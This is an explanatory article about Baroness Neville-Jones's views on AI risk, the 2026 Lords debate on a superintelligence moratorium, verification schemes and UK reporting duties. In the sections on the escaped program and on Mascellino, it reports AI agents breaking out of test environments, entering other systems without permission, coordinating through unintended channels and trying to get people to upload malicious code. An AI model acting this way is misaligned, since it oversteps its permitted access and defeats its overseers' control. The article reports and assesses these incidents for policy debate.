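# Pauline Neville-Jones on artificial intelligence, risk and national security in the House of Lords

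## Who Neville-Jones is and what she has said about AI in Parliament

Pauline Neville-Jones, Baroness Neville-Jones (born 2 November 1939), is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. She was a diplomat for more than thirty years, chaired the committee that assesses secret intelligence for British ministers, and served as security minister under David Cameron. Her main statement on artificial intelligence is a speech of about four minutes on 29 January 2026, in a Lords debate on superintelligent AI (AI that would far exceed the best human ability across all domains). She said an internationally agreed moratorium on developing such systems was highly desirable but out of reach in the short term. She also wanted researchers and companies in Britain to tell the state what they were doing.

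The text is in Hansard, the official, lightly edited record of what members say in Parliament. The independent website Parallel Parliament reprints it as *All 1 Debates between Baroness Neville-Jones and Baroness Blake of Leeds* (2026). Before that speech there is very little from her on AI, though there is a good deal on security and some on science.

### From intelligence to cyber security

Neville-Jones joined the Diplomatic Service in 1963. She headed the Cabinet Office secretariat for defence and overseas affairs from 1991 to 1994. In 1993–94 she also chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior officials agree on what the intelligence agencies' material means before it goes to ministers. She left government service in 1996. From 2002 to 2005 she was non-executive chair of QinetiQ, a defence technology company that the government then partly owned. She also chaired the Information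 Assurance Advisory Council, a British forum on the security of information systems, until 2007.

She entered the Lords in October 2007 as the Conservatives' shadow security minister. When Cameron formed his coalition in May 2010, he made her minister of state for security and counter-terrorism at the Home Office, with a seat on the new National Security Council. She left that job at her own request in May 2011 and immediately became the government's special representative to business on cyber security. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page, however, gives the end date of her ministerial job as 5 September.

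That last post is the part of her career closest to her later arguments about AI. In January 2026 she cited companies' poor record on cyber security as an example of why they need to be pushed to take responsibility for a dangerous technology.

Neville-Jones sat on the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy from May 2012 to March 2015 and again from July 2019 to 31 January 2023. She was on the Lords Science and Technology Committee from June 2015 to July 2019 and again from 31 January 2023 to 27 January 2026, two days before the superintelligence debate. She therefore had a regular chance to question science ministers during the years when the British government took up AI safety.

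### The Bletchley summit and the AI Security Institute

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks, but they took on no binding obligations. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute at the same time to test advanced models. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

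Sunak's ministers decided against an early AI law. Their 2023 white paper set out five principles and left existing regulators to apply them. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, defended this approach to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 13 February 2024 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Baroness Young of Old Scone asked her whether it was a bit risky to wait. McLean thought it was the right decision for the moment, because the regulators have the expertise in their own sectors, but agreed that somebody needed to watch it carefully. A month later Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, told the same committee that the institute had begun testing models before and after release, and that the government was spending £10 million on skills and support for the regulators.

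After Labour took office in July 2024, Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, told the committee on 5 November 2024 that he would put the AI companies' voluntary code on a statutory footing. The companies would then have to submit their models for testing before release, and the institute would become an arm's-length body with some independence. Three weeks earlier, however, the science minister, Lord Vallance, had told the committee that he thought AI policy had focused almost exclusively on safety and needed some rebalancing.

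Neville-Jones attended all four hearings. She asked McLean nothing in February. Her exchange with Donelan was about skills and the cost of visas, and did not touch on AI. She pressed Donelan on how a researcher earning about £35,000 could pay £5,000 or more up front to come to Britain, and said it sounded like a Home Office policy rather than a national one. When Donelan would not concede that the charges were a barrier, Neville-Jones said she was sorry that the minister did not recognise what many others did.

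Her exchange with Kyle is more interesting in hindsight, because he described the cyber security bill that she was trying to amend two years later. She asked when the government would publish its long-term plan for research infrastructure, and whether the Treasury really supported the ambition. Kyle began by acknowledging her previous role in government. He said a classified briefing on his first day in office had alarmed him, and that he had requested a cyber security bill within a couple of days. He went on to computing power, data centres and a forthcoming AI action plan. Neville-Jones called this fantastic news, asked for a timetable, and said she wanted ordinary laboratories to get a share of the money too. Kyle was the one who brought up AI, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger asked the questions about losing control of it later in the session.

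### In the chamber, 2023 to 2025

Peers were already discussing superintelligence before the summit. In the debate of 24 July 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2023), the crossbench engineer Lord Ravensdale asked peers to take seriously the small chance of a very bad outcome from a machine that outdid humans in every area, and compared the possible shock to Cortés's arrival among the Aztecs. He wanted the white paper's principles put into law. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, was wary of scaremongering about the future and preferred to separate hype from reality.

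Neville-Jones does not seem to have spoken in the Lords debates on AI in this period. The index of her speeches on Parallel Parliament has ten entries between 9 February 2023 and 31 October 2024, three of them on Ukraine and none with AI in the title. It has no entries between 17 July 2023 and 26 January 2024, when the July debate, the summit and the King's Speech debates of November 2023 took place. Another gap, from 5 March to 9 May 2024, covers two more obvious occasions to speak: the 22 March debate on the AI Regulation Bill, a private member's bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond, and the April debate on AI in weapon systems. She also took no part in the Lords questions on AI of 26 June and 24 October 2023.

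There is no known statement by Neville-Jones about AI from the period around the summit, but the index goes by title and could miss a passing remark. If she made one, it was most likely in the foreign affairs debate of 5 March 2024 or the King's Speech debate of 25 July 2024.

Her silence on AI is not evidence that she favoured or opposed regulation at the time of Bletchley. Peers choose which debates to join, and she made only ten speeches in about 21 months. She did not sit on Stowell's committee, which was starting an inquiry into large language models that summer, or on the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. She may have been worried about AI but busy elsewhere, or she may not yet have given it much thought; her silence fits both explanations equally well.

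The closest forerunner of her 2026 speech is one she gave on 31 October 2024 in a debate on science and the economy, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2024). She warned that science was becoming a source of hostility between states, citing China's exploitation of it, and complained that the liberal democracies had no agreed strategy. She argued that they should not put the problem off just because it was difficult. She seemed to take a similar attitude in January 2026, when she urged the House to organise early and avoid an expensive recovery. But the 2024 speech was about research, universities and investment, and she did not mention AI.

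An undated UK Parliament list of 26 speakers, which includes Neville-Jones, almost certainly comes from this debate. It also names Viscount Stansgate, who opened the debate according to UK Parliament's *The contribution of science and technology to the UK economy* (2024), and Lord Mair, whose remarks on skills she took up.

Five weeks later she spoke about cyber security again, supporting an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill on the security of digital identity services. Lord Holmes describes her speech in *Data Use and Access Bill cyber security digital verification service*. She cited a government survey in which 75% of senior managers rated cyber security a high risk and an important priority, and pointed out that this had not led them to assign responsibility within their firms for managing the risk. The date was probably 3 December 2024, since Holmes quotes another supporter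 of the amendment from that day. Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Neville-Jones* page counts only 99 words from her on the whole bill, but they include the complaint about company boards that she applied to AI in 2026.

### A dated list, and a warning about one archive

Westminster Brief's *Baroness Neville-Jones* page attributes some other people's words to her, so readers should be careful with it. Of the two passages under her name for 29 January 2026, one is the government whip's reminder about speaking times and the other is the opening of somebody else's speech. For a debate on the Chagos Islands on 30 June 2025, the page attributes to her a reference to "my namesake, Alice Liddell", whose name she does not share. Parallel Parliament's *UK-Mauritius Agreement on the Chagos Archipelago* (2025) shows that her actual speech that day opened with an apology for not rising at the right point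 in the list.

The archive is also the source for three of the dates below, 7 January and the two in September 2026. Parallel Parliament gives the January entry some support by crediting her with 316 words on the same bill, but this confirms only that she spoke on it.

- **31 October 2024**, debate on science and the economy: warns that science is becoming a cause of international hostility.
- **5 November 2024**, Science and Technology Committee: questions Peter Kyle on research infrastructure and the Treasury.
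- **3 December 2024** (probable date), Data (Use and Access) Bill: supports a cyber security amendment.
- **7 January 2026**, Crime and Policing Bill: speaks, apparently in favour of a legal defence for cyber security researchers.
- **29 January 2026**, debate on superintelligent AI: her main statement on AI.
- **3 and 7 September 2026**, committee stage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: speaks on amendments, including her own on the reporting of incidents.

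### How much a peer can achieve

A speech in the Lords changes no law. UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a general debate as a chance for members to use their experience and draw the government's attention to their concerns, which is about right. The debate of January 2026 was a question for short debate, a timed debate on a question to the government that ends without a vote. Speakers had an advisory four minutes each. The whip interrupted Neville-Jones to remind the House of it, and she finished with a single sentence. (Another whip had given the same reminder directly after her speech in October 2024.)

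A speaker can hope for a useful reply from the minister, who has to answer in public at the end of the debate. Members can hold the government to that answer later. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister names Neville-Jones and Baroness Foster as having raised the cyber capabilities of AI, assures them that the government is monitoring these closely, and points to its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. This is a modest result for a four-minute speech, since the minister acknowledges the concern and cites something the government had already done.

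Oral and written questions work in much the same way, with less room for argument, and are useful for getting a fact or a date. Neville-Jones had made little use of written questions. By January 2026 she had not asked one since the July 2024 general election, and she had not introduced a bill of her own.

An amendment gives a peer more leverage because it attaches to a bill that the government wants to pass. Many bills go through Grand Committee, which is open to all members of the Lords and considers amendments without voting. Most amendments at this stage are therefore probing amendments, which a peer tables to make the minister explain what a clause means and often withdraws after hearing the answer. If the answer is poor, the peer can bring the amendment back at the next stage, called report, and ask the House to vote. Even if the peer wins, the House of Commons can remove the change.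 Peers often achieve more without a vote, when the minister responds to the problem raised in committee with a government amendment that deals with part of it and the peer drops the original.

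## Whether to seek an international halt to superintelligent AI

On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban, for its support. Hansard (2026) records nine more speakers and the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who did not mention a moratorium in her reply. Hunt and four others wanted a moratorium or a prohibition, and another four thought such a measure unworkable or unwise. Neville-Jones, who spoke second, shared the supporters' fears about superintelligent AI, but for the time being she was as pessimistic about a moratorium as its opponents were.

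### Her argument

Neville-Jones began by agreeing with Hunt that there was real danger ahead. She saw an immense benefit on one side and "a catastrophe for humanity" on the other, but gave no probability and did not describe how the catastrophe would happen. Her only example was an unidentified AI program that had escaped on to the internet by itself. There were better examples within months. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and similar incidents at OpenAI and Meta. None of these models was superintelligent, but they had gone where their developers did not intend, which is the sort of thing that worried her.

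She then said that any policy that did not lead to control, or help people keep it, would end in something like disaster. She did not define control, which could mean human control over the machine or the state's control over the people building it. Her own proposals concern only the second kind.

She then turned to Hunt's question, saying that a moratorium would be "highly desirable" but that she did not think it possible in the short term. The only reason she gave was that the US, while Donald Trump was president, would not regulate the development of AI or help others to do so, and would more likely stand in the way. She was therefore pessimistic about starting an international dialogue "on the basis of a moratorium". She did not say that a halt would be impossible to enforce or that it would give China the lead.

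From this she concluded that Britain had to act "on our own recognisance", and then turned to the duties she wanted to place on researchers and companies. She attributed the same conclusion to Hunt, but this overstated Hunt's support for her position. Hunt had said that Britain should take the lead in seeking an international agreement.

This last step is the weakest, because acting alone does badly on her own test. A British reporting duty would cover Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but would not control a system built in California or China. Timing is also a problem. Trump's term runs until January 2029. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones told the House that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years, which would leave some time for a treaty under the next president. In a later debate on AI regulation, however, the crossbencher Lord Tarassenko said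 that Anthropic put the chance of AI recursively improving itself by 2028 at more than 50% (Hansard 2026, 4 June). If Anthropic is right, a moratorium would matter most during the years when Neville-Jones thought it impossible.

### The case for trying now

Hunt's best argument was that no government, whether in Washington, Beijing or London, wants to lose control of its weapons and infrastructure, which could happen if it builds AI into them. Governments share this interest even though each AI company feels it has to move faster because its competitors are doing the same, and the major military powers have a similar motive. He admitted that these were "not exactly fertile times" for international agreements, but said states had reached them in times as bad or worse, citing a landmark nuclear treaty in the 1980s and then the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified.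 He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

Lord Strasburger supported a moratorium because of the size of the risk. He said that nobody in aviation or the nuclear industry would accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that the estimates for superintelligence are well above that. He conceded that a moratorium would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but saw no other hope. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, wanted Britain to lead diplomatically, perhaps starting with the Commonwealth. Her call for "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations" suggests that she also recognised the enforcement problem.

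The Bishop of Hereford made a different argument, which does not depend on any forecast. He said that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that it is hard to see how an algorithm could capture them. He thought a moratorium was the only safe way forward until developers can build such virtues into machines and can shut the machines down safely.

The precedents are weaker than their advocates made them sound. Hunt's nuclear treaty was presumably the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019. Clement-Jones said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years, but the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. Both treaties still did a lot of good, and a partial agreement on AI that lasted thirty years would be much better than none. The bigger difference is that governments could give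 up nerve gas or a class of missile without losing much, while many of them expect advanced AI to make their countries richer and stronger.

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought the idea to the Commons in a bill that would make developing superintelligent AI a crime in Britain, punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the bill would also oblige the government to seek a global ban. Britain would therefore both act at home and negotiate abroad, whereas Neville-Jones rather assumed in her speech that it had to choose between the two.

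### The sceptics

Tarassenko, an engineer, said that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He reached this view after talking with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but he did not give their reasons. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, which the Conservative Baroness Harding had suggested, and a consultation on rules for the general-purpose systems that would arrive first.

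Lord Patel, a crossbencher and a doctor, said that moratoriums would not work. He argued that researchers need to learn quickly how proteins cause or prevent disease, and he did not think they could do so unless AI was allowed to advance. He wanted Britain to set its own limits and work with countries that had already begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from Labour, went further and asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligent AI.

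The Conservative frontbencher Lord Markham made the most developed argument. He said North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium, huge facilities and the resources of a state, and the rest of the world can see them being built. Superintelligent AI would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He also thought that whoever developed it first would probably take everything. A one-sided moratorium would therefore restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on, and this worried him more than the dangers of Western development. Instead, he wanted heavy spending on testing and on a kill switch that Britain could offer to everyone.

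Hunt had asked about an international moratorium, and nobody in the debate had proposed a one-sided one. Markham's argument still has force against Hunt if some states could break a treaty without being detected, because the moratorium would then be one-sided in practice.

### Could anyone verify a halt?

The most detailed attempt to answer Markham comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned for years about superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and assumes that the two do not trust each other. Members would limit the scale of AI training and the more dangerous kinds of research, while keeping today's safe applications.

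Verification would focus mainly on chips, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised processors that only a few companies can make. The agreement would cover any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, about two ordinary servers' worth. A technical body would track the chips, verify how their owners used them and evaluate models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections, and the technical body could update the thresholds as methods changed.

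MIRI has also replied to the objection that some countries would stay outside. It argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect a rival project without every country joining. This is a good answer to Markham about al-Qaeda, because a terrorist group would have to buy or rent a great many chips from suppliers inside the coalition.

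It becomes a less complete answer over time. If training a dangerous system took a giant data centre, inspectors could ignore anything small, and a threshold of two servers would be unnecessary. The low figure suggests a similar expectation that the necessary computing power will fall, or a worry that someone could spread it over many sites. Inspectors can count chips, but research is even harder to police because they cannot see ideas. Since the council decides unanimously, either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities.

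In the June debate the astronomer Lord Rees drew a contrast similar to Markham's, though he was discussing breakdowns and sabotage rather than a moratorium. He said that nuclear inspection works because making bombs requires large, conspicuous facilities, and that controlling people who write computer viruses is much harder. Training the most advanced models currently looks more like the nuclear case, because it takes a lot of electricity and hardware. Tarassenko's word "unenforceable" therefore seems about right for research but too strong for large training runs, provided that the leading governments want to enforce the rules. But MIRI's plan cannot start without the United States, so Neville-Jones's objection applies to it.

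### Would Washington take part?

Neville-Jones predicted that the US under Trump would not regulate the development of AI, would not help others regulate it, and would probably obstruct them. Events in the following ten months are relevant to all three predictions.

The first evidence came in February at the AI summit in India, where Michael Kratsios, the leader of the American delegation, spoke about "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, which MeriTalk describes as in line with the administration's position. Later in the year all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding American framework that calls for light-touch regulation and discourages them from setting up new AI regulators.

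The Trump administration was more active domestically than Neville-Jones's speech suggested. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. Two days later Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the order compelled developers to submit new frontier models for review, and asked whether Britain would also require testing. In the same debate Lord Taylor of Warwick called the American scheme voluntary and urged ministers to go further.

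Taylor was right. The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells several agencies to do two things within 60 days. They must set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models, so that the director of the National Security Agency can decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". They must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The same section says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. (Taylor did mix up two parts of the order. The "clearinghouse" he mentioned coordinates the repair of software flaws and does not vet models.)

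Even this order was weaker than first planned. The White House had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about competitiveness, and the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The government had still not published the framework by 9 September, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

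On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of checks: controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. Mascellino points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it does allow that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

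On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that they will form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim for a board committee meeting by that same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

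Her first prediction has held so far. Neither the order nor the accord places a legal duty on anyone who develops a frontier model, and the order explicitly rules out licensing. She did not foresee, or at least did not mention, how much the administration would do without regulating. It is now setting dates for outside audits of the same companies that a moratorium would have to stop. The audits fall short of a halt, but they show that the administration is not as indifferent as her remarks suggested.

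The prediction that Washington would not help others is mostly right, with one technical exception. Lloyd said in the January debate that the United States belongs to a ten-member international network on measuring advanced AI, which AISI coordinates. Shared measurement methods would help any country that wanted to regulate.

It is harder to say whether the US would actively block a moratorium. Its conduct in India and at the G20 fits her prediction, but the British government has not proposed a moratorium for the US to block.

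## What researchers and companies should have to tell the state

Neville-Jones spent the second half of her speech on what Britain could do alone. She began with a consultation and a national dialogue on AI, then turned to the new duties.

### The proposals

AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead the consultation and start the dialogue. Neville-Jones expected much of this work to concern researchers. According to Hansard, she said they should have to "tell government where they are and what they are doing", but should not have to reveal their progress to the world.

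Neville-Jones called companies that merely use AI "a different kettle of fish". They usually apply it to something narrow, such as improving a product. But AI can do unexpected things even in narrow uses, so she wanted to require these companies to report what they were doing and to subject this to "the normal processes of audit". She saw it as a matter of corporate governance, the rules on how boards run their companies and account for them.

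The distinction between researchers and companies that buy AI is sensible. Researchers are advancing the technology, and the state needs to know how far they have got, but publishing the details could give away commercial secrets or help someone do harm. A company that buys AI knows less about it, so the worry is whether its board understands what the company is doing. The distinction works less well for a laboratory such as Google DeepMind, which does research, sells products and uses its own models. She presumably meant such a laboratory to report as a researcher, but she did not say so.

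Her words "required" and "obliged" suggest legislation, but she named no statute, regulator or penalty. She also gave no threshold, so the duty could cover a doctoral student, as a member of the research community, or a bakery that answers emails with a chatbot, as a user of AI. Her mention of audit might exclude the bakery, since most small companies in Britain are exempt from audit.

Auditors of larger companies would need standards to audit against. They have long-established ones for accounts, but none as settled for AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes AI verification, which means checking claims about how developers built and tested a system, as an emerging field. Neville-Jones had only four minutes to speak and may have expected the consultation to settle this.

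### Are the two institutes separate from government?

Neville-Jones called the institutes "bodies separate from government" and thought this would give their work more weight with people. She is wrong about AISI. On the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the science department. That description may be out of date, since Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) came from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But ministers still treat AISI as the government's own source of expertise. She may have been thinking of Peter Kyle's promise to make it an arm's-length body.

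AISI can still tell ministers unwelcome things. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read this out to senior MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). But AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, and another prime minister might have kept it private.

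A more practical difficulty is that AISI tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. If it led the consultation, it would be discussing new legal duties for companies whose goodwill it needs.

The Turing Institute has a better claim to be separate. Five universities and a public research council set it up as a charity in 2015. But it depends largely on public money, including a five-year grant of £100 million from 2024, and ministers have used this to steer it. In July 2025 Kyle told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security and warned that the government might review its long-term funding. Its chief executive announced her resignation two months later. With that remit, the institute could advise the government well on secret research, but it is less suited to leading a national dialogue that the public would see as independent.

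### The escaped program

Nothing in Neville-Jones's speech identifies the program that had "escaped autonomously on to the internet". She gave no name, developer or date.

Two other peers mentioned a hacking campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025. Baroness Foster said that Anthropic's model had carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks by itself, on behalf of Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The campaign does not match Neville-Jones's description, because people had set the model to work. She also cannot have meant the better-known escapes of summer 2026, which had not happened yet.

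In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave Parliament the government's account of those later incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported cases of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, doing things their operators did not intend. One exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

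Narayan added that every incident arose in testing or development, sometimes after the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and that AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting on that premise after they reached the real internet. He thought that existing security practice, with proper monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

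She mentioned the escape while arguing that companies using AI should report to the state and have their use audited. These incidents do little to support that proposal, because the organisations whose agents misbehaved were building or testing models. A bank's report on its customer service chatbot would have contained nothing about them. The incidents better support the duty she proposed for researchers, under which AISI would have been one of the bodies reporting.

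### The comparison with cyber security

The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, the latest available when she spoke, mostly supports her view that companies had not "fared all that brilliantly" with cyber security. 72% of businesses said cyber security was a high priority for their senior management, but only 27% had a board member responsible for it, down from 38% in 2021. She had complained of the same gap in December 2024. But the survey covers many very small firms, and large companies do considerably better.

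It is less clear that better company governance would deal with the particular danger she raised. According to Narayan, the organisations affected in the summer's incidents had all met their own countries' cyber security standards.

Reporting a risk can also take the place of dealing with it. In a July 2026 debate on national resilience, reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill*, Baroness Wheatcroft said she had noticed in business that people tended to believe a risk had been dealt with once it was on the register. A list of a company's AI uses could easily have the same effect. She proposed involving everyone in the company in dealing with the risks, which is harder to achieve by law than an annual report.

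### Reports or tests?

Lord Tarassenko wanted the consultation he proposed on general-purpose AI to consider the pros and cons of putting AISI on a statutory footing and legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing. He pointed out that this testing currently relies on voluntary agreements.

His idea would give the state a way to check what companies tell it. A report contains only what the developer knows and is willing to admit, while a tester may find something the developer missed. But a tester who receives a finished model learns little about the research behind it, or about what the company does with models it has not released. This gap has become serious. AISI's letter to Burnham said that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. A duty on researchers to say what they are doing would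 cover such work if they did it in Britain, so the state would learn more from both measures than from either alone.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, accepted neither. She said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use, because they understand the risks in their own sectors, and cited the data protection regulator's guidance on AI among other examples. For the most advanced models she preferred cooperation. She said that close work with the laboratories had allowed AISI to test more than 30 models, and she thought this was "the best way to proceed". She would not speculate about further legislation. Her reply to Neville-Jones covered only the voluntary code of practice on cyber security and did not address reporting or audit.

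Lloyd's approach partly meets Neville-Jones's concern about companies that use AI, since a bank that uses it badly already has to answer to the financial regulator. It does not meet her concern about research, because a system still in the laboratory has no point of use. Testing thirty models without compulsion is respectable, but a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. By October the government was less comfortable with relying on voluntary cooperation. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks.

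### Disclosure laws abroad

California and the European Union have already legislated on some of the questions Neville-Jones left open. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

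The summaries come closest to the duty she wanted to place on researchers, since they go to the state and the developer does not have to publish them. They are narrower than her proposal because they cover only catastrophic risks and a handful of companies.

The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows a model will pass 10^25 operations. It must then report serious incidents and give the Commission technical documentation on request. But the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, so it would not cover some of the people she had in mind. Neither law makes ordinary companies report all their uses of AI, so her proposal on this point goes well beyond both.

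These laws also weaken the objection that a British reporting duty would be a heavy burden, because the large laboratories could send the UK government much of what they already prepare for California and the European Union.

### Who in government should be in charge

California and the EU each name an office to receive the reports, but Neville-Jones did not. The closest she has come to the question since is a speech on 9 July 2026 that was not about AI. The archive lists it under "Defence Readiness Bill", but that bill did not yet exist. Lord Harris of Haringey had tabled a question for short debate on the government's progress in drafting it (House of Lords Library, 2026). Westminster Brief prints the speech without naming the speaker, but the next speaker says she is following Neville-Jones.

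She welcomed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, due for its second reading the following Tuesday, as an important part of wider resilience, though she thought it had taken too long to arrive. She asked what ministers meant by a "whole of society" approach. Finland can keep much of its population alive underground in an emergency. She doubted that Britain would want to go that far, but thought it had a lot to learn from the Scandinavian countries. She wanted an honest national dialogue that included the possibility of some kind of national service. Given NATO's assessment that Russia might step up its aggression by 2030, she thought Britain was leaving itself too little time to prepare.

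Her complaint about how government divides responsibility for security is more relevant here. She was surprised that the science department was responsible for secure cyber structures in government as well as for promoting science and technology, and said that "dotting responsibility for security around government seems pretty odd" when the Cabinet Office had previously done the job. The same complaint could apply to putting AISI in the science department, but she did not say so.

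### The prospects of an AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes that the government's 2026 legislative programme included no such bill. In September the government refused to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligent AI but did not rule out narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Narayan said in October that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". They then chose to amend the cyber security bill in a way that could extend it to some AI developers.

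MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pressed for more in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. One chapter describes ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. Together, these two gaps cover Tarassenko's idea and part of Neville-Jones's.

Burnham moved towards Neville-Jones's position in principle on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted developers to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", and independent experts to check how they manage the risks. But he differed from her on the method. He wanted an international agreement through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, and did not announce a British AI law.

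Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law, and that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

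There is some evidence that regulation delays access. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, 7% of model releases were late or missing in Britain and 11% in the EU. The gap is four percentage points, even though the EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain has none. A confidential report to the government would be a much smaller demand than the EU's rules, and a company that already reports to California would have little reason to withhold a model from Britain over it. Reynolds's objection is stronger against compulsory testing, which could delay a release.

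## Which cyber incidents must be reported, and whether AI firms are covered

In 2026 the government had a cyber security bill going through Parliament but no AI bill. Neville-Jones tabled two amendments to the cyber bill's clause on reporting incidents, while other peers tried to use the same bill to regulate AI developers.

### What the Bill changes

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the NIS Regulations, the 2018 rules on the security of the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It adds large data centres to the list of essential services and extends the rules to medium and large managed service providers, which run IT for other organisations and often have deep access to their systems. The attackers who hit Marks & Spencer in April 2025 got in by deceiving such a provider. At the Lords second reading on 14 July 2026, reprinted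 by Westminster Brief, the minister said that medium and large providers make up less than a tenth of the managed service providers active in Britain but earn about 97.6% of the revenue.

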